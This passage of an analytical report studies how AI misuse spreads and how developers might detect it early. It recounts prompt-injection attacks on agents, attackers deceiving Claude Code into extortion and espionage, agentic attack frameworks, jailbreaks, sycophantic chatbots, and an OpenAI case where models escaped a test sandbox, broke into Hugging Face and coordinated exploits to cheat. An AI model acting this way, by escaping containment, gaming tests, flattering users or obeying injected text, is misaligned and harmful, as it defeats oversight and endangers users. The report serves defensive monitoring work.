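Prompt injection followed a different timeline because the harm depended on what agents could access. The same technique that made a Twitter bot say something silly in 2022 could install software on thousands of computers once an agent could get credentials for publishing software. To anticipate where it will do damage next, observers should look at what enthusiasts have recently started letting their agents control.

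In July 2026, the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text intended to make agents send cryptocurrency (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). By August, criminals were developing tools for such attacks, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) describes tests at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten frontier models bypassed their users' policies to lift spending caps. A cap offers little protection if the agent can change it, so a bank or payment service should enforce it outside the agent's control.

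## Criminals and state groups as early users

Prompt injection took nearly four years to spread from the programmers who demonstrated it to criminals building tools for it. Other harmful practices start with threat actors, meaning people or groups that use a model to attack, defraud, spy on or otherwise harm others. If the most capable threat actors work out a method and the rest copy it, a developer that catches the most capable ones learns what to expect from the rest. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which publishes reports on people it has banned from Claude. Its reports of August 2025, November 2025 and September 2026 are far enough apart to check whether later attackers used the same methods as earlier ones.

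### August 2025: extortion and ransomware for sale

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions that falsely described the work as authorised security testing. Claude Code helped decide how to enter networks and which data to take, and used stolen financial records to work out how much to demand. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000.

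Anthropic forecast that this way of working would become increasingly common, but it gave no date or number.

The report also covers someone in Britain who sold ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The seller had advertised packages for $400 to $1,200 on criminal forums since at least January 2025, but seemed unable to write the encryption or fix faults without Claude. Anthropic also found North Korean workers using Claude to keep remote engineering jobs they had taken at Western companies under false identities. North Korea had previously trained such workers for years, but these workers apparently could not write basic code or a professional email on their own.

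The same report also includes skilled users. A Russian-speaking developer with strong knowledge of Windows used Claude to write malware, and samples appeared on a public scanning site within two hours of Claude producing the code.

### November 2025: a state espionage campaign

Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. A summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, reports about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group convinced Claude that it was running defensive tests for a security firm, much as the extortionist had. Claude carried out 80–90% of the operation by itself.

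In August, Anthropic had described another Chinese group that spent nine months attacking Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases, using Claude for advice and programming. The attackers in the November case instead built software around Claude Code that let it carry out one stage of an attack after another and choose what to do next.

The order of the two main cases is some evidence against the idea that states lead and criminals follow. The extortionist was letting an agent make decisions inside victims' networks before Anthropic reported the state campaign. But the report dates reflect only when Anthropic was ready to publish, and either practice could have started much earlier.

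### September 2026: seven kinds of harm

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It groups them into seven categories: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (collecting one model's answers to train another). In the hacking cases, Anthropic found that the method it had documented in November 2025 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated.

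| Attacker | Scale | Main use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state espionage group | More than 20 organisations targeted | Running most routine work and rebuilding malicious software that security products had detected |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group | In one theft, login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours | Nearly all of the work in that theft |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted | Searching around the clock for unknown software flaws |
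| One French-speaking political activist | 42 targets, with access to at least 14 | Directing teams of agents and writing custom software |
| Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days | Repeating one successful approach with small changes |

Attackers were evidently attacking more targets with less labour. The 2025 extortionist reached about 17 organisations in a month, roughly one every two days, while the criminal who went after AI companies attacked seven or eight a day. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic counted organisations the extortionist may have harmed, but counted companies the other criminal attacked whether or not they were harmed.

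These people were not early users of the newest models. The operations Anthropic described ran on Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Apart from one distillation case, it found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in them, and it credits the safeguards on those stronger models for this. The cases can therefore show how attackers organise their work, but not what they would do with the best model available.

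Distillation is the one category in which volume stood out. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports Anthropic's accusation that operators affiliated with Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day at their peak, from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 860 requests per account per day. A developer ranking individual accounts by volume would have seen only a small part of the operation unless it had first linked the accounts.

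### What 832 banned accounts reveal

Anthropic's threat reports describe its most striking cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger group of 832 accounts that the company banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and investigators had found the accounts, and the researchers selected them from a larger number of bans because they knew enough about how each had been used.

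They summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that security teams use to describe attacks. It divides attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as gaining entry or stealing data. The accounts produced 13,873 observations and covered all 14 tactics. Most people wanted help preparing attacks. About 69% used Claude to develop attack tools, and only 6.5% used it to move from one compromised computer to another on the same network.

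Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of ratings for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. Multiplying the ratings would have given zero whenever one was missing, such as when someone had built working malware but had no known victim. The score therefore measures how much an account should worry defenders and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

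The median attacker used Claude for 16 techniques in each half of the year, but the mix changed. Tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%, while searching for accounts inside networks rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% to 56.1%.

Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to this rise. It could account for all of it, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk attackers use a model in each half-year, and the developer always catches 40% of the low-risk group. If it catches 20% of the higher-risk group in the first half, 33% of the accounts in its records are higher-risk (200 of 600). If it catches 51% of that group in the second half, the share rises to 56% (510 of 910), even though the attackers' behaviour has not changed.

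Anthropic improved its detection during the study, partly in response to the extortion case. But Guru and colleagues also saw people with little or moderate skill asking for help inside live networks, which had previously been rare outside a small high-risk group. The rise is probably partly real, but its size is uncertain. Because it is a change in shares among selected accounts, it only weakly supports the paper's claim that more attackers are using AI.

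The behaviour that ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attack techniques, leaves out is more useful for early warning. The espionage group of November 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100, but it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. The group stood out because its agent linked the stages of an attack and made decisions between them without waiting for a person. ATT&CK has no category for this, so a person who types 30 commands and an agent that chooses and runs the same 30 look identical in the catalogue.

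An observer who only counts known techniques will notice a new practice late, because it will rarely have a category yet. Simple measures of use would not have helped much either. Guru and colleagues note that the highest-risk attackers are not always the most prolific, and 80% of all the accounts misused Claude Code, so using an agent did not set an account apart. To notice a new practice early, someone has to read how the work fits together.

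### The rise in attacks since September 2026

Outside evidence that AI-assisted attacks were spreading came in November 2026, when *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in them since September. Organisations in several sectors told the agency about attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let agents probe a computer system for weaknesses and exploit them. Their makers originally intended these programs for authorised testing.

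The attacks were familiar but faster, more persistent and lower in cost. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new and that the frameworks left plenty of traces for defenders to spot. The agency said a framework called ARTEX was attracting the most attention.

American agencies have reported similar activity. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, warns of campaigns since at least October against infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) adds that criminals and others had misused ARTEX since at least August. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving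 automated AI tools.

None of these agencies gave a total. The FBI also named no culprits, so its warning doesn't show whether state groups or ordinary criminals drove the increase. Evidence from private companies is mixed. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) describes a report that attributes to AI a rise in attacks that some firms are struggling to handle, but other firms disagree.

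Even specialists needed time to recognise the rise in attacks, and anyone who relied on public statements would have learned of it about two months after it began. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported no rise in attacks comparable to the record number of software repairs that summer. In early November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts still had not observed a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC said that a marked rise in attacks had begun in September. These statements are compatible, since attacks could have increased noticeably without matching the surge in repairs.

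### How much warning the 2025 cases gave

The lead time depends on which earlier event counts as the signal.

| Possible signal | Date | Months until September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First known advertisements by the ransomware seller | January 2025 | 20 |
| Report on extortion with a coding agent | August 2025 | 13 |
| Report on the state espionage campaign | November 2025 | 10 |
| Release of ARTEX | July 2026 | 2 |

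The twenty-month lead is an overestimate because it compares two different practices. The ransomware seller used AI to write a product, while the later attackers used agents to break into systems. The two reports on agents are a better match and give a lead of 10 to 13 months. This lead is measured from publication dates, so all of it was available to outsiders. An organisation that took the August 2025 report seriously had a year to close old weaknesses, and the NCSC believes that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

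The match doesn't show that later attackers copied earlier ones. Better models may explain much of the change, as they may for the larger tasks that Codex users began to set. Anthropic's publicity may also have given some attackers the idea.

The dates also don't show who was first. Anthropic could report only the people it had caught, and somebody else may have been running such attacks for months before August 2025. The NCSC noticed an increase in September 2026, but Anthropic's cases show a lone activist using agents by spring 2026. If the test of spread is use by lone individuals, the lead, counted from the November report, was only about four to seven months, and the extortionist had already met that test in 2025.

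ARTEX suggests a different way for tools to spread from experts to everyone else. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) relays an account from The Hacker News in which attackers abused the tool within weeks of its public release. GitHub stopped hosting it on 8 October. In scans up to 24 November, researchers counted 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, and 7,596 of them (90%) first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and authorised testers, so the total isn't a count of criminals. Still, it shows that removing the original copy did little to stop people from using the tool.

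The state group had to build its own software in 2025. By 2026, at least two of the attackers in Anthropic's report were using public frameworks that did much of the same work. Watching the experts gave earlier warning, but it did not show when the method would reach people who could not have built the software themselves. The release of a free tool did show this, but only a month or two in advance.

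### Novices appear early too

Expertise does not fully explain who came first, because some of the earliest cases involved people who were not highly skilled. The ransomware seller and the North Korean workers are clear examples. The two undergraduates in the Chinese-speaking group are weaker examples, since they were studying computing and one had been an intern at a security company.

Across the 832 accounts, an attacker's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the other parts of the risk score, so it explained about 8% of the variation in them. Whether the attacker used a chatbot, a coding agent or a programming interface made no clear difference either. Anthropic now considers an attack's sophistication an unreliable sign of who is behind it, because individuals can run campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier.

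Johnson describes an attacker who chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and told an AI agent to find a way in, without explaining how. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a weakness. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, who presented the case, said the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave such decisions to agents.

Still, the record probably exaggerates the role of novices. A beginner who depends on Claude for every step leaves a long trail of incriminating requests, whereas an expert may ask for one harmless-looking piece of code and do the rest elsewhere. Experts are also better at hiding. The sample of 832 included only people whose actions were known in detail, which favours those who did much of their work through their Claude accounts.

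Designing some operations also took skill. The Russian espionage group worked with a custom toolkit, and its members stepped in mainly to refine the instructions that its AI agents followed. Many people could run such a system once it existed, but far fewer could have designed it. Experts may therefore still be the first to build new methods, even though they no longer have a long head start in using them.

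Developers would miss too much if they watched only known state groups. A sharp fall in the human effort spent on each victim is a better sign of misuse, whoever the attacker is. The extortionist, the espionage group and the lone activist all showed this drop, though they had little else in common.

### Slow and failed adoption

Criminals do not adopt every new technique as soon as it becomes possible. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude to move through a network, the activity most closely tied to high risk scores. Preparing tools remained far more common throughout the year, although more capable agents were already available.

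Criminal forums contain some evidence about adoption, but it is easy to misread. The ransomware seller posted video demonstrations on at least three forums, and another criminal showed off a way to profile victims from stolen data with Claude on a Russian-language forum. These posts establish that someone had a product or an idea. Sellers have the same reason to exaggerate as the makers of overhyped criminal chatbots, and an advertisement doesn't show whether anybody bought the product. To measure adoption, researchers would need evidence of repeat purchases, working copies in other people's hands, or customer complaints. Complaints would also show what was holding the practice back.

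Failure is easier to see in influence operations, which try to shape public opinion while hiding who is behind them. Anthropic banned an account that it traced to a French advertising agency. The operation ran about 70 fake news sites, matching social media accounts and more than 250 other accounts that posted comments. Real readers showed little visible reaction to most of what it put out, which included at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

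Most of the other influence operations that Anthropic found also had little or no genuine audience, partly because the company stopped several before they could build one. Those with the widest reach already had state radio or television to carry their material. AI had made articles easy to produce but had not attracted readers, so a developer that counted only articles would have seen propaganda grow very quickly even though its readership had grown very little.

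A group that has been blocked can disappear from a developer's records and still be a threat. In October 2024 a North Korean group opened four Claude accounts. Automated checks banned two immediately, and the group abandoned the others without sending a prompt. The group's wider campaign went on to compromise more than 140 victims by other means, according to outside researchers whom Anthropic cites.

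### Attackers whom developers cannot see

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without an account, are the largest gap in what developers can observe. The NCSC named cheap open models as one of the two kinds of access behind the recent attacks. Loui said that older ones, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, worked well enough for many attackers because the models' safeguards were easy to overcome. Developers may see less misuse in their own records as more attackers move to models they can run themselves.

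The other kind is illegally resold access. A customer's program connects to a commercial model with an API key, a secret code that identifies the account to bill. Criminals collect keys that companies have left exposed in public code or apps, or steal them during break-ins, then use them or sell them to resellers. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen keys, and ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks.

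This makes usage records misleading in two ways. The attacker's work appears under the name of an innocent company, so a sudden increase in that company's use may look like a successful new product. One attacker can also rotate among many keys, which makes a long campaign look like several short, unrelated ones. A good study of adoption has to follow the same user over time, which is hard when that user keeps changing identity.

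Some resellers also cheat their customers. One group advertised cheap Claude access, secretly sent requests to a different model and stole the customers' Anthropic login details to sell. These customers would not have appeared in Anthropic's records until someone used their stolen accounts.

Occasionally a middleman lets a developer see activity it would otherwise miss. Anthropic accuses the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing their own customers' requests to Claude and returning the answers as their own. CyberScoop reports that, according to Anthropic, a user probably affiliated with China's army submitted surveillance footage that reached Anthropic this way. The user had apparently chosen a Chinese service, and Anthropic saw the footage only because the request was secretly passed to Claude.

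The published cases are also few and deliberately chosen. Anthropic says those in its September 2026 report are its most notable and novel, not typical misuse. They can help identify new practices but are a poor basis for estimating how common any of them are. The company also benefits from appearing vigilant, and outsiders cannot examine the conversations behind most of its conclusions.

Victims' reports can fill some of the gaps, since an attack leaves traces whichever model the attacker used, but they are biased towards attacks that defenders notice. The NCSC expects that future frameworks may be built for stealth, in which case reported attacks could fall while successful ones increase. With influence operations, by contrast, a developer may see the planning before anything is public. Anthropic cannot follow such an operation outside Claude, so it depends on journalists, social media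 companies and researchers to find out whether anyone paid attention.

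## What watching heavy users misses, and how to score it

A developer that concentrated on its heaviest or most skilled users would miss some problems, even if it could see every account. Some harms arise among people who aren't trying anything new. Some warnings are false, others are correct but lead to no change, and some abilities appear in the laboratory before any outsider can use the model.

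### Harm among ordinary users

Long conversations with a chatbot can harm people, and having them takes no special skill. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, by their own account or a relative's. Many belonged to a support group for such users. The researchers defined 28 behaviours, such as a user expressing a delusion, and had a language model look for each one in 391,562 messages.

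More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, meaning flattery or excessive agreement. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. Conversations tended to go on much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship. The study had no comparison group of unharmed users, so it can't show how unusual these rates are or whether the chatbots caused the delusions.

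These people had ordinary skills but were heavy users. Their logs average about 20,600 messages per person, including the chatbot's replies. A ranking by volume might well have put some of them near the top, where their heavy use would have looked like satisfaction. Dependency and addiction were among the allegations in seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025.

Reading a random sample of messages would not have helped much either. Only 69 messages in the logs were confirmed expressions of suicidal thoughts, so a sample of 1,000 would have had about a 16% chance of including at least one. The chance would presumably be far lower in logs from the general public.

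Journalists and psychiatrists were better placed to notice this kind of harm. Journalists referred some of the 19 to the researchers, and Moore and colleagues cite a separate review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test of chatbot behaviour linked to delusions, reports that general collections of chat logs don't capture the long conversations of vulnerable people. A developer would have to follow individuals over months to see such harm emerge.

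A faster-moving failure occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. In training, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

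Before the launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company decided the good results outweighed the testers' impressions. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the old version.

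The testers noticed a problem that the numbers had not shown, which supports listening to experienced people. But a vague complaint about tone is hard to act on. The user trial was misleading because people often like agreement, so the fault itself could raise the update's score. OpenAI has since promised to block launches on qualitative evidence even when such trials look good.

OpenAI also admitted that it had been slow to recognise how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. This use made sycophancy much more dangerous, but because asking for advice takes no technical skill, a search for users doing something impressive would probably have missed it.

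### Two false alarms

ChaosGPT caused alarm in April 2023. It was a version of Auto-GPT whose user had told it to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. It tried to recruit other agents to help. When Vice published *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, ChaosGPT's only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

ChaosGPT was a false alarm as evidence that agents could soon cause a catastrophe. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* concluded more narrowly that ChaosGPT lacked both the intelligence and the means to use dangerous weapons, but that if someone builds an AI capable of severe harm, only one person has to ask for it. Somebody had already asked ChaosGPT, which was enough to establish the point about intent. Early-warning records should therefore list what people attempt separately from what works.

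WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals in mid-2023, looked more serious. The security firm SlashNext asked it to write an email that would trick an employee into paying a fake invoice, and called the results "unsettling". Krebs on Security (2023) found from posts on a hacking forum that the person promoting WormGPT had extensive experience making and using malicious software. WormGPT's Telegram channel gained more than 5,000 subscribers in a week, which *WormGPT cybercriminals AI tool gained over 5000 subscribers in just a week* (2023) presented as evidence that criminals were adopting it rapidly.

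But some subscribers may have joined the channel without buying the product, and some may have been researchers or journalists. SlashNext had tested whether the chatbot could write a good email, which doesn't measure how many criminals used it. According to Sophos' *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs*, WormGPT's developers soon shut it down, ostensibly because the media attention alarmed them.

Later research found little sign of the predicted boom. In August 2023, Sancho and Ciancaglini concluded in *Hype vs. Reality* that generative AI was not disrupting the criminal underground. A year later, Trend Micro's *Back to the Hype* reported that criminals seemed to have given up training their own language models and were jailbreaking existing ones. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of AI in cybercrime communities, cites an analysis of 160 forum threads that found very little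 successful adoption of custom-made criminal models, and reports similar findings of its own.

Criminals did go on to use AI heavily, as the attacks of 2025 and 2026 showed, but mostly through mainstream and open-weight models, not the specially built chatbots they were expected to flock to. Since the original alarm didn't separate the forecast that criminals would use language models from the forecast about which ones they would use, both its supporters and its critics can claim to have been right.

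### Eight years of warning about sexual deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic fake image or video made with AI. According to Anderson, of Stanford University, someone created a Reddit forum on 2 November 2017 for pornographic videos in which AI had placed celebrities' faces on other people's bodies, and it soon drew several thousand visitors. DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* describes how another Reddit user posted FakeApp, a program that made such videos far easier to create, in early January 2018. Reddit banned the forum, but the practice continued elsewhere, and by 2023 one of the largest deepfake forums hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people.

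Anyone who had followed these communities knew that people would use an easy image editor to make sexualized deepfakes of others without their consent. In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added a "Spicy" mode to the image generator of its chatbot, Grok. On 14 August, Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025), sent by a coalition of non-profit groups, asked American regulators and prosecutors to investigate the tool. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026) reports that a letter in 2025 warned that xAI was one small step from releasing "a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". Three experts told Reuters that the company had ignored such warnings.

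The surge began about four and a half months after the request for an investigation. On the social network X, people could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok's account, in one line, to put the person in a bikini. Interest jumped on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Reuters counted 102 attempts in a ten-minute period on 2 January. Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases and partly in seven.

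Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, 14 times as many as in the previous nine. They estimated that at least 1.8 million, or 41%, were sexualised images of women. Even in this case, the measured size of the problem depends on the definition. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research and campaign group, counted just over 3 million sexualised images, or 65%, because it included images of men and children. In another sample of more than 20,000 images, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing.

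Unlike prompt injection, this misuse had a workable remedy. X restricted the feature to paying customers on 8 January, which greatly reduced the number of images, and the following week it barred requests to put real people in revealing clothes. Grok's separate app and website still allowed sexual images in private. Months later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that researchers thought filters added since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, although explicit deepfakes remained. The company could have added such filters in August, but it acted after a public outcry that led to official investigations. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) mentions one in Britain.

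The Reddit users of 2017 showed the demand eight years early, but watching them could not have revealed when the practice would reach millions of people. The campaigners of 2025 came much closer on timing because they looked at what a new product made easy. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that skilled users were still exchanging tips on Telegram for getting convincing results, but most users on X only had to write a sentence. Once a harmful practice is well known, the best sign that it is about to spread may be a product that removes the remaining effort.

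### Abilities that appear first inside laboratories

By 2026, developers were finding some of the most important abilities in models that the public could not use. Before outsiders had access to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic knew how good it was at finding software flaws. The company then gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software first. Many of OpenAI's mathematical results that year also came from unreleased models.

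An accident at OpenAI showed how much earlier people inside a company could see signs of trouble than people outside it. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that helped them cheat. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a timeline in which signs appeared weeks earlier. Models in training had been given tasks that were mistakenly impossible, and had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat. OpenAI patched the weaknesses and resumed training. Within days the agents had recreated their communication channel, which they later used in the break-in.

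Customers could not have given this warning because they had no access to models in training. OpenAI's staff had seen part of the problem but underestimated it. Laboratories can therefore ignore a correct warning in their own records as easily as one from outside.

Restricted release also makes outsiders less useful because fewer of them can try the model. If a behaviour appears in one query out of 100 million, a billion queries from the public would almost certainly reveal it at least once, while a million queries from selected partners would have about a 1% chance. Partners are likely to resemble one another, too. A group chosen to repair software may never ask the model for personal advice or try to make it rebuild an old game, and is unlikely to include fraudsters.

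Partners' findings may also stay private, which is sensible for dangerous flaws but prevents anyone else from using the findings as a signal. A related model released to the public later may have extra safeguards, as Fable 5 did. Watching ordinary customers can then reveal what gets past the safeguards, but not everything the model can do without them.

Outsiders' work with older models still shows what people want to do, and a laboratory can test whether its unreleased model makes those things easier. But as the gap between public and internal models widens, any programme that watches only customers will miss more new abilities.

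### The main cases compared

The table uses the earliest dated evidence of each practice and the milestone that best represents its spread. A different milestone would change some lead times considerably.

| Case | First appearance | Spread | Lead time | What the developer knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | July 2020 | Standard in training by 2023 | 2½–3 years | Had reported GPT-3's poor multiplication |
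| Locating photographs with o3 | April 2025 | Viral the same month | Days | Unclear, but the ability was not new |
| Solving Erdős problems | January 2026 | OpenAI's result, May 2026 | 4½ months | Laboratories were already trying |
| Decompiling games | November 2025 | Many projects by October 2026 | 11 months | Already sold models for programming |
| "DAN" jailbreak | January 2023 | Other forums, February 2023 | 1 month | Unclear |
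| Self-directed agents | March 2023 | Programmers, late 2025 | 2½–3 years | Unclear |
| Unattended loops | May 2025 | Anthropic's plugin, December 2025 | 7 months | Unclear |
| Prompt injection | May 2022 | Cline attack, February 2026 | 3 years 9 months | Learned from a private report |
| Break-ins by agents | August 2025 | Marked rise, September 2026 | 13 months | Learned from accounts it banned |
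| Sexual deepfakes | November 2017 | Grok, January 2026 | 8 years 2 months | Public warnings by August 2025 |
| ChaosGPT | April 2023 | No harm followed | None | Public from the start |
| WormGPT | July 2023 | Little adoption | None | Sellers advertised it |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | April 2025, in testing | All users within two days | Days | Some testers felt uneasy |
| Chatbot-linked delusions | No known signal from skilled users | Press reports by 2025 | None | No launch test for sycophancy |
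| Mythos Preview's hacking skill | Inside Anthropic | Restricted release | None from users | Knew first |

Ten of these practices appeared among outside users and later spread, with a median lead of about 12 months. An observer would have had less time than that to respond, because the lead includes the time before they would have noticed the practice.

The two longest leads, for sexual deepfakes and prompt injection, were of little use. Both practices stayed limited for years, until a company built a product that spread them much further. A long lead can therefore mean that early users were right about the practice but didn't usefully indicate when it would spread.

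Developers clearly learned something new from outside users in only two of the ten cases, prompt injection and the break-ins. Step-by-step reasoning was probably a third, since OpenAI had published GPT-3's failures at multiplication before players found a way round them. In the other seven, either the developer already knew something relevant or the record doesn't show what it knew, so the method's score on this point could be much higher or lower than three in ten.

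As a collection of well-known cases, the table can't supply precision or recall.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all new practices that spread. The best available figure is about 9%, the share of jailbreak families in Shen and colleagues' data that reached nine prompts. Other practices may spread more or less often, but 9% is a reasonable starting point for an example.

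Suppose heavy users produce 1,000 new practices in a year and 9% of them spread. Assume also that a filter, either software or a team of analysts, flags 80% of the practices that will spread and 20% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Did not spread | 182 | 728 | 910 |
| Total | 254 | 746 | 1,000 |

Only 72 of the 254 flags are right, or 28%. The filter is fairly good, but the practices that go nowhere are so numerous that a fifth of them outnumber four-fifths of those that spread. In general, if b is the base rate, s the share of spreading practices that the filter flags, and f the share of the others that it flags, precision is:

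bs ÷ [bs + (1 − b)f]

With a base rate of 2%, only 7.5% of the same filter's flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct at a 9% base rate, the filter would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 20% to about 8% without missing any more of the practices that spread.

A second check can improve precision. If a different analyst reviews the 254 flags with the same accuracy and makes unrelated mistakes, 94 flags remain and 61% of them are right, but the process catches only 58 of the 90 practices that spread. In practice, two analysts would often fall for the same impressive demonstration, so the gain in precision would be smaller.

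A precision of 28% may still be good enough. It is about three times the base rate. If each flag takes two days to investigate, the team spends about seven days for each correct warning. That is little work for advance notice of a new kind of fraud but may be too much for a harmless prompt. A programme could therefore use a loose filter for severe harms and a strict one for everything else.

### Designing a prospective test

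A prospective test would record predictions in a register before anyone knew the results. Each entry would describe a practice, state the probability that it will spread and give a deadline. Entries would have to be specific enough to check, such as "At least 100 separate accounts will attempt this method by 31 December" rather than "Criminals will adopt AI". Publishing a dangerous method would help attackers, so misuse predictions need restricted access. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes that national AI safety institutes run secure registers for experiments on whether AI helps people cause harm, and the same arrangement would suit misuse predictions.

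A developer also has to decide in advance what counts as spread. It might draw 100,000 accounts at random in January, remove the heavy users it plans to watch, and follow the rest for a year. A practice would count as spreading if fewer than 0.1% of the remaining accounts used it in January and at least 1% used it in some later month. Closed accounts would stay in the total. The register would list blocked practices separately.

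To find out whether heavy users are worth watching, the developer needs a comparison group of ordinary users. Analysts would use the same filter to collect new practices from both groups, without knowing which group each practice came from. The developer should follow the same ordinary users for months, because a sample of isolated conversations would miss harms that build up slowly.

Another comparison would show whether the developer learns anything from heavy users that it hadn't already learned from internal tests. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, AI alone and the two together, to separate what each contributes. Similarly, one team could make forecasts from internal tests, another from heavy users' behaviour and a third from both. If the third team did no better than the first, the user data would have added nothing, even if the second team's forecasts were accurate.

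The test should be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. If 28% of heavy users' practices spread, compared with 9% of ordinary users', that would require a little over 100 practices from each group. If the true rates were 15% and 9%, it would require about 760 from each. To conclude that the groups were equally informative, researchers would have to show that any difference fell within limits they had set beforehand. Finding no significant difference in a small study would not be enough.

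Probabilities allow a finer score than a count of right and wrong flags. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting 1 for a practice that spread and 0 for one that didn't, so lower is better. In the example above, someone who gave every practice a 9% chance would score 0.082. Someone who gave the flagged practices 28% and the others 2.4% would score 0.069. This improvement is modest, and sounds much less impressive than catching 80% of the practices that spread.

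At the end of the year, a separate team would list every practice that met the rule for spread among the ordinary accounts, including those that heavy users never showed, without looking at the register. Comparing this list with the register would give recall, the share of the listed practices that the register contained. The team would also need customer complaints and reports from doctors and victims, because usage records can show that people are talking to a chatbot for longer, but not whether it is harming them.

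## Running an early-warning programme

A team can use a register of predictions to check afterwards whether its forecasts were right, but it has to act before it knows. It therefore needs a fixed procedure for deciding how to respond to odd observations, and several sources of observations, because each source misses some things.

### Six steps from observation to decision

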